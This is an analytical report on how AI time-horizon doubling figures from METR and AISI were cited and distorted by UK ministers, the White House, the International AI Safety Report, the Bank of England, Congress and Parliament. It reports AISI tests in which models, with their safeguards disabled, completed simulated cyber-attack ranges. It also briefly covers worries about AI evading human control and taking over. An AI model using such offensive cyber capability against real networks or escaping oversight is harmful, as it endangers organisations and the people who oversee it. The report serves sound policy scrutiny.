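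AISI kept the token limit so that it could compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit probably lengthens the measured doubling time as well as shortening the horizons. According to AISI, recent models benefit disproportionately from a larger token budget, so a low cap on every model would reduce the newest models' horizons most.

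By May, models had nearly saturated the suite even with the cap. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend. If Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was on that trend, the 80% horizon should have been under an hour by spring 2026. Instead, these models were reliably completing tasks of eight hours or more. AISI did not know whether they marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, and its tasks were too short to show where the models would start to fail.

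### Where "four months" came from

In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis cited no document for the four-month figure and said only that AISI had assessed it. The eight-month figure they compared it with came from the public *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In its May account, AISI gave 4.7 months as its latest estimate before the letter and called that estimate internal.

AISI's figure of 4.7 months rounds to five, but the letter says four. Somebody may have worked from AISI's description of 4.7 months as around half its November estimate of eight, which would give four. Alternatively, AISI may have rerun its calculation with Mythos Preview included and given ministers the new result. The letter gives the figure straight after its passage on Mythos, which fits this second explanation. But AISI mentions no such calculation in May, when it was still unsure whether Mythos Preview belonged to a new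 trend.

The public evidence for a doubling time of about four months was METR's January estimate for models since 2023, which rested mainly on software tasks and a 50% success rate. AISI later compared its own result with METR's data and calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for models since late 2024 at an 80% success rate, or four months with Mythos Preview included. The ministers cannot have relied on AISI's four-month figure, because METR did not add Mythos Preview to its results until 8 May.

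Rounding the doubling time from 4.7 months to four makes a large difference over a year. Task length grows by a factor of 5.9 at the first rate and eight at the second, so the letter implies about a third more growth than AISI's February estimate. Four months was an inaccurate report of that estimate, but it may have been closer to the truth by the time the ministers used it, because the two newest models had already exceeded the February trend.

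The comparison with "every 8 months previously" is weaker. AISI believes that progress had sped up, and METR's data for the same years show the same thing. But the ministers compared a central estimate from February, which begins in late 2024, with an upper bound from the December chart, which goes back to early 2023. If the doubling time for the earlier period was six or seven months, which an upper bound of eight allows, the speed-up was smaller than the letter implies. By May, AISI itself had stopped describing the figure as an upper bound and called it simply "our November 2025 estimate of 8 months".

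The ministers could easily have been accurate by writing that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete in AISI's tests had been doubling about every five months, and that the newest models were ahead of that trend. The claim would have been just as alarming to businesses, and AISI's publication in May confirmed it.

### What each document kept

The table compares how the main documents treat the qualifications needed to interpret the doubling time. "Dropped" means the document gives the figure without the qualification. The table omits the factsheet because it gives no doubling time. The techUK and Computer Weekly articles match the open letter's column.

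| Qualification | AISI, December 2025: summary | AISI, December 2025: body | UK government, press release | Kendall and Jarvis, open letter | AISI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figure is for cyber tasks | Kept, but not in the opening line | Kept | Kept, as "some cyber tasks" | Dropped from the sentence, implied by the context | Kept |
| Task length is what doubles | Kept, but not in the opening line | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
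| Length means human working time | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Success rate | Dropped | Kept (50%) | Dropped | Dropped | Kept (80%) |
| Period covered | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Eight months is an upper bound | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Many task lengths are estimates | Dropped | Kept | Dropped | Dropped | Kept |
| Token cap | Not given | Not given with the figure | Not given | Dropped | Kept |
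| Not a forecast | Dropped | Kept, in the introduction | Kept | Dropped | Kept |
| Tests differ from real attacks | Dropped | Kept | Kept | Dropped | Kept |

The omissions distorted the result in different ways, but each made the threat seem larger or more certain than AISI's evidence supported. Without the words "cyber tasks", the result seems to apply to everything AI does. Without the warning about forecasts, a description of the past reads as a firm prediction. When the distinction between tests and real attacks is left out, success on small self-contained systems can look like success against a company's defended network.

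Dropping the upper bound in December hid the possibility that progress was already faster than the headline figure, but in April the same omission made the acceleration look larger. Leaving out the token cap made the models look weaker, because readers could not know that AISI had deliberately held them back. The effect of omitting the success rate is harder to classify. Most people would probably assume that a model that can complete a task does so reliably, and AISI's 80% standard is closer to that assumption than the 50% behind the December chart. Relying on estimated task lengths could bias the result either way.

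The most serious of these omissions was the unit, task length, because the other qualifications make little sense without it. Readers who are told only that capabilities are doubling don't know to ask which tasks the figure covers or how often the model succeeds at them.

### What officials said after the letter

The version of the letter dated 22 April, a week after publication, still contains the four-month sentence. Other official warnings that year made the point about speed without giving a number. In June the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes them as writing that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years". AISI had used nearly the same phrase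 in May about the doubling of task length. The agencies applied it to how often businesses should review their plans.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office, also gives no doubling time. It was issued on 30 November as Andy Burnham, the prime minister, appeared before a committee of MPs, and it describes frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected". This wording is vaguer than the sentence in the April letter and, taken literally, harder to defend. On software tasks, METR's November results were close to what its January trend had implied. The claim was better supported on cyber tasks, where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded AISI's trend.

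The statement is mainly about the risk that AI systems will improve themselves without human direction. Burnham asked AISI to publish the briefing on that subject, and Downing Street released AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the same afternoon. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. A doubling time for cyber tasks has little bearing on whether those methods work.

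The Prime Minister's Office promised to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, review every department's cyber defences and provide another £500 million for work that includes testing frontier AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Kendall and Jarvis had told businesses in an April letter that the plan would appear "shortly". At the doubling rate the ministers cited, AI capabilities would grow almost fourfold between the letter and the plan's publication.

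Besides its narrow suite, AISI tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model must carry out a long attack in stages. In December 2025 it reported that models still struggled with these. By May 2026 a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, succeeding in six of ten attempts on one and three of ten on the other. The networks were small and undefended, and the model began with access to them. AISI did not calculate time horizons from the ranges because it had only two.

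AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, covers the institute's hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier range that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, and AISI had not planted a route through it. Both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every run they completed, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI called this "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what they can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

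In May, AISI wrote that its figures did not show how models would perform against defended systems in the real world. This result partly addresses that limitation. Zero Energy is still a simulation, but it is much closer to a protected company network than the narrow suite of small puzzles used to calculate the doubling time. It also shows recent change more clearly than another doubling time from that suite could, because by the spring the best models had nearly reached the limit of what the suite could measure.

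The NCSC, which had advised AISI on its harder ranges, used the new evidence to address businesses again. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes the progress of frontier models as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. AISI released a paper with its results that readers could use to examine the test, whereas Kendall and Jarvis had given readers no such reference for the four-month figure in April.

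## What government economists and expert panels made of the trend

Between January and June 2026, METR's trend appeared in two White House economic reports, an international scientific assessment and a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England. The White House economists cited it as one of several signs that AI is changing fast, while arguing for deregulation and American leadership. The scientists projected it to 2030 and explained why the projection might mislead. The deputy governor took it as a reason for central banks to prepare for surprises. Neither the White House nor the Bank of England used it to calculate an effect on growth or jobs.

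### The White House sentence and its chart

The president's Council of Economic Advisers described task length as "doubling every 7 months for the past 6 years" in the part of the January White House report that covers AI performance. The sentence doesn't mention software, a success rate, when the six years ended, or that task length means a human's working time.

A chart on the next page gives most of these missing details. Its title specifies software engineering tasks and a 50% success rate, and its axis shows hours of work for a human engineer. The latest model shown is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. But the council cited METR's March 2025 announcement for the sentence, so the six years run from GPT-2 in early 2019 to early 2025.

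The council's chart uses a linear scale from zero to six hours instead of METR's logarithmic one, so every task of a few minutes or less sits at the bottom and the newest models rise steeply. Readers can see that growth was fast, but not whether the doubling time stayed at seven months.

In April the council repeated the sentence in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, chapter 5 of the White House's annual Economic Report of the President. It made one improvement, adding a reference to the chart so that readers could find the success rate. The chart still ended with Opus 4.5. The doubling time in the sentence was still a fair average for the years since 2019, although METR had by then estimated a little over four months for recent models.

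In both versions, the council put an older and more outdated claim just before the sentence. It wrote that the best AI agents were "currently" unable to carry out substantial projects by themselves or to fully replace even a remote executive assistant. This claim also came from METR's March 2025 announcement, but a description of what AI can do goes out of date faster than a growth rate does. In the 13 months to April 2026, task length would have grown by a factor of 3.6 at the seven-month doubling rate, and by a factor of about eight at METR's rate for recent models.

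### From task length to deregulation

Both White House reports compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled away from the rest of the world, and discuss whether AI could cause a second divergence. The council expects AI to raise growth mainly through total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, but notes that these gains can take decades to appear. Much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology that firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. The council therefore recommends watching for earlier signs in investment, performance and adoption, because it reasons that investment makes AI more capable and cheaper, so more firms use it and AI companies earn more.

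Task length is one of the council's signs of better performance, alongside exam-style test scores and falling prices. The council also reported that the computing power used to train a model had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, or doubled every six months. Leading AI companies' revenue was tripling every year, or doubling every seven and a half months. The council summarized the trends by writing that "many of these metrics are doubling every few months", which is a loose description of six to eight months, though the price of using AI was changing faster, falling by at least a factor of nine a year.

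The council did not use the trend in its figures for economic growth. It collected nine studies of AI's effect on GDP, with results from about 1% to more than 45%, and seven of the nine appeared before METR introduced its measure. Most look ten years ahead, and all but one assume that AI replaces human labor only in part. Ten years of doubling every seven months would multiply task length by more than 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. The council avoided this conflict by not extending the trend. It excluded AI that can do everything humans do from its analysis, but noted that one 2001 model predicted growth of 45% a year in that case.

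The trend would have been most relevant to jobs, where the council called the evidence mixed. One study found falling employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations such as coding, while another found no link between exposure to AI and unemployment. The council observed that new technologies have usually led to more employment and higher earnings in the long run, but it allowed for an exception if AI "develops agency" and can work as independently as people do. A few pages later it wrote that AI was becoming better able to manage larger projects on its own, but it didn't connect this evidence to the exception.

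To show that the United States leads, the council counted large AI systems, and 154 of the 331 worldwide in 2024 were American. It also cited a Microsoft estimate that only seven countries had a model among the top 200, and that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven, trailed the United States by just 11 months. It did not use task length for this comparison either, even though its chart includes the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. At a seven-month doubling time, a model 11 months behind would complete tasks only about a third as long. Combining the doubling time with the 11-month gap would have helped the council's case, because a short lead matters more when growth is fast.

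The April chapter goes on to defend the administration's policies, including immediate write-offs for the full cost of data center equipment, exemptions for data centers from some environmental reviews, and a December 2025 executive order to reduce barriers in state law. The council estimated that deregulation could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual GDP growth for two decades. The trend makes the policies look urgent, but this estimate comes from an earlier study of deregulation across the whole economy and would be the same whether task length doubled every four months or every two years.

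In its passage on investment, the council described the "scaling laws", the observed tendency of AI models to improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It warned that because these are patterns in past data and not laws of nature, "they could someday end". METR's trend is also a pattern in past results, so it could end too, but the council gave its warning three pages before the sentence on task length and did not repeat it there.

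### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting reports, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate experts to advise on them. The writers do not recommend policies.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published that October, defined the 50% time horizon much as METR does. They reported that the best result had risen from 18 minutes to more than two hours within a year. They gave no doubling time or projection, but those figures imply a doubling time of 4.4 months or less. They added that growth might be similar in operating a computer through its screen and in self-driving, where AI performed worse and the evidence was weaker.

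The October update also covers tests that more closely resemble ordinary jobs. The best agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks in a customer service simulation, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. Bengio and colleagues found that overall employment and wages had changed little, even though many people were using AI for coding and other knowledge work. They presented the longer time horizons as a real advance but did not treat them as a measure of how much work AI could take over.

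Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) charted the trend at an 80% success rate in the full edition of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. They reported that AI could complete software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes about 80% of the time, and that the length of tasks it could complete at that rate had been doubling roughly every seven months. Elsewhere they reported that the most capable systems succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of just over two hours, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 25 minutes.

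That winter, the White House chart and the Safety Report gave very different figures for the same measure, though both were correct. The chart put the best model at a little under five hours, about ten times the half hour in the Safety Report. The chart included a newer model, which accounts for a factor of about two. The rest of the gap comes from the different success rates the two used.

The choice of success rate affects the growth rate much less than it affects the length of the horizons. Fox, one of the Safety Report's writers, points out in the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the 80% chart shows shorter horizons but the same exponential shape. Readers can therefore use either chart to judge how fast AI is improving, but they need to know which success rate a chart uses to judge what AI can be trusted with today.

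### The projection to 2030

Bengio and colleagues went further than the White House by extending the trend. They wrote that if it continued, AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, at an 80% success rate. This is consistent with a doubling every seven months, which would take the task length from 25 minutes in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to nearly 80 hours, or about ten working days, by January 2030.

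The result depends heavily on the doubling time. At the rate METR estimated in January 2026 for models since 2023, the same starting point would lead to about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, by the same date. Bengio and colleagues covered evidence published before December 2025, so they could not have used that estimate. Their October figures already suggested faster recent growth but covered only one year, and there is good reason to base a four-year projection on a longer record.

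Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons for caution. An 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional settings, where a company would want AI to work without supervision. Success also falls as tasks get longer, so reaching a dependable rate may take new techniques. And the test tasks lack the features that METR calls messiness, such as limited resources, incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Bengio and colleagues thought these differences might make progress look greater than it is. They also found few projections for work outside software, and considered it unclear how far the gains would carry over to fields with less training data and results that are harder to check.

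The same chapter presents four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD considers all four plausible:

- If progress stalls, AI can quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but it makes errors and needs a lot of human help. This scenario cites METR's study.
- If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but lacks a robust ability to learn new skills.
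- If progress continues, AI can complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month, with people giving high-level directions.
- If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and can do the job of a remote employee.

The third scenario and the projection a few pages earlier both assume that current progress continues, but the scenario reaches month-long tasks and the projection only tasks of several days. The success rate probably explains much of the gap. METR's original forecast put month-long tasks in late 2029 at a 50% success rate, while the OECD gave no rate for its scenario. The OECD also applied the month-long figure to professional tasks in general, though METR had forecast it only for software.

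The OECD presented the continued trend as one of four possible futures, which made it easier for policymakers to plan for a slowdown as well as a speed-up. It compared the stalled scenario to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. It compared continued progress to Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years for five decades. Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts about which path is most likely.

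Task length also appears in their discussion of whether AI could speed up its own development. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting put it at 20%, and skilled general forecasters at 8%. Estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. The forecasters treated success at long tasks as a reason to expect faster progress, but most evidently still doubted it would follow.

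### A central banker's three dates

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited the doubling time in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech at the European Central Bank's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, at the end of June. She said that the length of software task the latest models could complete doubled roughly every seven months "in 2019" and around every four months "in 2024". She added that advances that spring in finding cyber vulnerabilities suggested the doubling might now be faster still.

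The first two dates are wrong. METR's seven-month figure is an average for the years since 2019, and its data include only one model from 2019, too few to give a rate for that year. The four-month figure is an average for models since 2023. Breeden seems to have treated each average as the rate for a single year.

The mistake barely affects Breeden's argument, because METR's results show faster growth after 2023 than before. The third step has a different weakness. It moves from METR's software tasks to AISI's cyber tasks, and AISI was unsure whether the newest models marked a faster trend. Breeden reflected that uncertainty by saying that the advances "suggest" growth "may" be faster.

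The speech is easier to check than the UK ministers' letter in April. Breeden referred specifically to the length of software tasks, while the ministers had written about capabilities in general. She also cited a source for each of the three rates in a footnote. She left out the success rate and did not explain that task length is measured in human working time. Like the ministers, she then broadened the claim, concluding that "an already exponential increase in capability appears to be accelerating".

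To protect financial stability, she recommended that authorities expect cyber incidents that hit several firms at once, test for them, and consider requiring key firms to be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also described experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, on whether AI trading agents might all react in the same way and worsen a market panic. For payments, she asked how customers could safely authorize an AI agent to buy things and who should pay when it makes a mistake.

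None of these measures depends on a particular doubling time. Breeden used the trend to argue that surprises will come more often, and that banks and regulators should be ready for ones they cannot yet identify. She also listed capability as only one of four things that will determine how quickly AI changes finance, along with the supply of computing power, how widely firms adopt AI, and how investors pay for it all.

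She drew no conclusion about jobs from the trend. She called AI a likely source of long-term growth, citing a speech by the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026). Bailey cautioned that such gains may take time and that the effects on jobs are uncertain.

### What the summaries left out

The table shows what each passage tells a reader about task length.

| Passage | Figure | Success rate | Type of task | Explains that length is human working time |
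|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, sentence in both reports | Doubling every 7 months for 6 years | Not given | Not given | No |
| White House, chart in both reports | Lengths up to nearly 5 hours | 50% | Software engineering | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025, highlights | None | – | – | – |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025, main text | 18 minutes to over 2 hours in a year | 50% | Software engineering and reasoning | Yes |
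| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, key developments | Under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year | "Reliably" | Programming | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, executive summary | None | – | – | – |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, chapter on 2030 | 30 minutes, doubling every 7 months | 80% | Software engineering | Yes |
| Breeden, speech | 7 months, then 4 | Not given | Software | No |

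The Safety Report's short list of key developments includes the type of task and the human working time but leaves out the success rate. It says instead that AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that take a person about half an hour. "Reliably" here means an 80% success rate, or one failure in five, which the report's chapter on 2030 judges too low for many professional uses. Someone who read only the list would have more confidence in AI agents than the full report supports.

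The main text is not always more careful than the summary. In an earlier chapter of the February edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the "complexity" of software tasks AI can accomplish doubles about every seven months. They gave no success rate, and METR measures task length rather than complexity. By contrast, the box of key points that opens the chapter on 2030 keeps the condition that progress continues at its current rate, the limit to well-defined software tasks, and the doubt about other fields. It omits only the success rate and the doubling time.

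The executive summary of February 2026 leaves out task length. It tells policymakers that progress by 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate dramatically, and Australia's Department of Industry repeats that uncertainty in its summary, *International AI safety report 2026*. The conclusion of the April White House chapter also omits the figure, but keeps the case for deregulation and American dominance. Leaving out a number prevents readers from misquoting it, but anyone who wants one has to look in the body of the report or rely on somebody else's account.

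Accounts of the trend varied in whether they gave the success rate. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by the Safety Report's own authors about the October update, gives the 50% success rate and the type of task in a single sentence, so even a short account has room for both. The press release for the February edition, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, said that AI could complete some software tasks that take a programmer "multiple hours". The report's own list of key developments gives half an hour. The longer figure is consistent with a 50% success rate and the shorter one with 80%, but the highlight in the release doesn't include a rate that would help a journalist reconcile them.

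The version of Breeden's speech republished on the BIS website keeps all three rates but omits the footnotes, so its readers can't see that the figures come from METR and AISI or discover that the dates are wrong.

The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* repeated the seven-month figure, the limit to certain software tasks and the condition attached to the 2030 projection, but left out the 80% success rate. It added that the projected scenario was the one in which AI "becomes a real threat to jobs". Bengio and colleagues were more cautious about employment in their executive summary. They wrote that early evidence showed no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. They also reported that economists disagreed about whether new jobs would make up for the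 ones AI replaces.

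## How the trend was used in parliaments and in Congress

METR described its trend to the White House in March 2025, and a witness gave the doubling time to a House subcommittee that September. British parliamentarians discussed advanced AI in at least six debates and question sessions between December 2025 and June 2026, and nobody in those six cited a doubling time. Ministers spoke of an "upward trend" or a "sharp rise". Members who wanted to ban superintelligent AI, meaning systems that would outperform people at every mental task, relied on warnings from experts and on predicted dates.

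### METR's notice to the White House

METR told the US government about the trend four days before publishing it, in one paragraph of its submission on the administration's planned AI Action Plan, *Response to Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence* (2025). METR wrote that the time horizon of AI systems had grown more than 100-fold in five years, from a few seconds to over 30 minutes, and that if the trend continued, AI would be able to handle month-long tasks within another five years. METR gave no doubling time, but its numbers imply one of about seven months, since it takes about eight and a half doublings to go from five seconds to 30 minutes, and about as many to go from 30 minutes to a month of working time.

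METR explained that it measured the horizon by how long an expert would need to do a task, but it left out two limits that Kwa and colleagues stated in the paper that week. It did not mention that the tasks came mainly from software work, and it referred to "a given level of reliability" without saying that the level was 50%. Because of these omissions, which were METR's own, officials read that AI would handle month-long tasks "at or above the level of human experts" without learning that it might fail half the time.

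METR asked the government to do four things:

- Help AI developers protect their models from theft and misuse.
- Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the writing of standards for measuring dangerous capabilities, including the ability to work alone on long tasks.
- Prepare rules on reporting, outside oversight and security that would apply only above certain thresholds.
- Track how much of AI companies' own research AI was doing.

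The trend is most relevant to the request for standards, because it shows that AI systems' ability to work alone can be measured and is growing. METR based its warning about AI research on a separate result from RE-Bench, where AI systems had matched the 37th percentile of human experts. METR did not ask for a pause in development.

Five days later, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a fuller account in *The Rapid Rise of Autonomous AI* (2025). It gave the seven-month doubling time and the 50% success rate, and explained that task length means how long the task takes a human. It limited its forecast to software projects and noted that unclear goals and the need for coordination might make real work harder for AI.

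The group then argued that AI able to do four-hour tasks, such as debugging complicated security flaws, would pose heightened risks if misused, and that the risks would escalate at 12 hours. It offered no evidence for either threshold. The best models reached both lengths within a year, at a 50% success rate, according to METR's later measurements. The group called for "proactive governance" but did not propose a specific law.

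### Testimony in Congress

In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" and compared such a system to a country of geniuses in a data center, according to thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Clark asked for tighter export controls and a stronger federal capacity to test models.

Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, repeated this date three months later and added METR's growth rate. He testified at a subcommittee hearing on 17 September (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). He said METR had found that the length of tasks AI agents can perform "doubles roughly every four to seven months", and that this trend had held for six years. OpenAI's GPT-5, he said, could "coherently execute" tasks that take human engineers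 two hours and 17 minutes, and two more doublings, or eight to 14 months, would bring agents that could do a full eight-hour day's work.

Hammond's range was a fair summary of what METR knew at the time, since it covered both the long-run average and the faster rate of recent models. But only the slower rate had held for six years. Hammond said that the two hours and 17 minutes was human working time, but he left out the success rate. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5's horizon was only about 25 minutes, so "coherently execute" overstated what METR had measured. Hammond was also less cautious than Clark about the date. Clark had said that powerful AI could be buildable by then, but Hammond told the subcommittee that Clark "expects" it to arrive as early as that date.

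The forecast that models would reach eight-hour tasks was slightly too slow. In February 2026, five months after the hearing, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, though the estimate was so uncertain that the model may not have passed eight. Part of the apparent progress came from METR enlarging its task suite, which also raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon was still far short of eight hours.

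Hammond drew four conclusions for Congress. The government should monitor the most advanced AI in real time, as a matter of national security. It should strengthen export controls on advanced chips, because China was adding electricity supply much faster than the United States. It should invest in cyber security and in research on understanding and controlling AI, and it should be open to new forms of government institution. The doubling time best supports real-time monitoring, since a yearly review would miss a lot if task length grew three- to eightfold between reviews. The case for export controls also depended on Hammond's view that computing power would decide which country led.

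Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, was "far more skeptical" about human-level AI, because "we just do not know enough". She asked for human oversight, disclosure and independent audits to deal with present harms such as fraud and discrimination. Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, wanted a 10-year pause on enforcing state AI laws so that American companies could compete with China's. Neither discussed METR's figure in her opening statement. Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, asked Hammond about energy and about when AI would start building its own successors.

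Her second question led to a misquotation within minutes. Hammond called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" for that point and said he thought something like it would happen this decade. John McGuire, a Republican member, then told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026", and immediately asked Turner Lee for her date.

In June 2026 Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, described a METR trial in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026). The trial involved 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks. Outside experts predicted that AI tools would cut the time needed by nearly 40%, and the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. Rinehart concluded that AI "has real limits, especially at the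 upper end of the skill distribution".

Rinehart did not mention time horizons, but the trial does not contradict them. METR's horizon compares AI with a new hire, and these developers were experienced. The trial was also small, and it tested tools from early 2025. At METR's rate for recent models, the length of tasks AI could complete would have grown about tenfold by the time of the testimony. The 19% slowdown is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026, though this growth does not prove that AI would now save the developers time. Rinehart presented the trial alongside larger ones that found gains, including one in which software developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks.

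METR, Hammond and Rinehart disagreed about how much AI could do, but all asked the federal government for better measurement. METR wanted the Census Bureau to add more questions about AI to its regular survey of businesses. Rinehart wanted statistics showing whether AI had changed people's work, and advised Congress to plan for several possible futures.

People used the trend to support different policies. METR used it to ask for testing standards, and Hammond used it to ask for monitoring and export controls. The White House economists included it in a report that argued for deregulation. None of them used it to ask for a pause. The campaign for a pause was much more prominent in the British debates.

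### Warnings and dates at Westminster

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a Westminster Hall debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. MPs use these debates to raise a subject with a minister, without voting on it. PauseAI, a campaign group, had helped Mohamed prepare and had sent MPs a briefing. Hansard (2025), the official record, quotes him as saying AI was developing "at a pace we have never seen before". He called for an AI bill and suggested a parliamentary committee dedicated to AI.

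Mohamed said that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of one cyber attack by itself, that AI-enabled scams had risen by more than 450% in a year, and that up to 8 million British jobs were at risk. But neither he nor anyone else in the debate gave a figure for how fast AI's abilities were growing. AISI did not publish its eight-month doubling time until the following week, but METR's seven-month figure had been public for nearly nine months.

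Members proposed very different policies. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru wanted a global ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, asked for compulsory evaluation of the most advanced models before release. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive to expect hostile states to follow international rules, and wanted Britain to develop its own capabilities "at speed". All three assumed rapid progress, so their arguments did not depend on a doubling time.

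ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, helped Lord Fairfax of Cameron prepare the opening speech for a debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026. According to Hansard (2026), Fairfax told peers that superintelligence might arrive as early as 2030 and that there might be only five years to act. He wanted the government to prevent its development in Britain and to lead efforts towards an international ban. Baroness Cass feared there might be even less time. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said the technology was moving "far faster than anyone has expected". Baroness Bennett of the Green Party was more sceptical and pointed to experts who doubt that language models will ever reach human-level intelligence.

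The House of Lords Library's briefing for this debate cites AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the source of the eight-month figure. The briefing uses a different finding from the report, that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control "are improving", and adds that nobody knows how quickly they will advance. This was a sensible choice for a debate about control, since AISI's doubling time covers only cyber tasks. But peers who relied on the briefing would not have learned that AISI had measured a growth rate.

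Peers argued about dates without citing a growth rate. On 3 February Baroness Berger asked when the government thought superintelligence would be developed. Lord Leong answered for the government that some experts believe AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026). Berger took this to mean that superintelligence was likely within about two years, which was sooner and more certain than he had said. Lord Ranger, a Conservative, told the House that most experts predicted human-level AI between 2040 and 2045, if at all. None of the three named a source.

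METR's trend could not have settled the matter, because the forecast concerned month-long software tasks, which fall far short of everything people can do. But the forecast has a defined measure and can be checked as new models appear, while peers had no such way to test the dates they gave one another.

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, came closest to citing the trend. On the day the International AI Safety Report was published, he told the House that it had found AI capabilities "improving more quickly than anticipated", and he asked for a commission of experts to study the effects. He did not quote the report's seven-month doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate, which would have shown peers how fast AI was improving.

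### The call for a moratorium

The Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligent AI on 29 January. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer whom ControlAI also supported, argued that AI companies could not be expected to slow down by themselves because they were racing each other. He quoted AISI's warning that in a worst case people could suffer a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced AI (Hansard, 2026). He argued that no country had an interest in that outcome, and that governments had reached agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally difficult times. He reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined it.

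Lord Strasburger, Baroness Foster and the Bishop of Hereford supported a moratorium. The objections were mainly practical:

- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the Trump administration would stand in the way.
- Tarassenko thought it would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, and a consultation on whether the law should compel companies to open their models to AISI for testing.
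- Lord Patel expected moratoriums to fail and wanted regulation that preserved the benefits of AI, for example in medicine and energy.
- Lord Markham, for the Conservatives, argued that superintelligent AI would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. If only some countries stopped, North Korea or a terrorist group might get there first.

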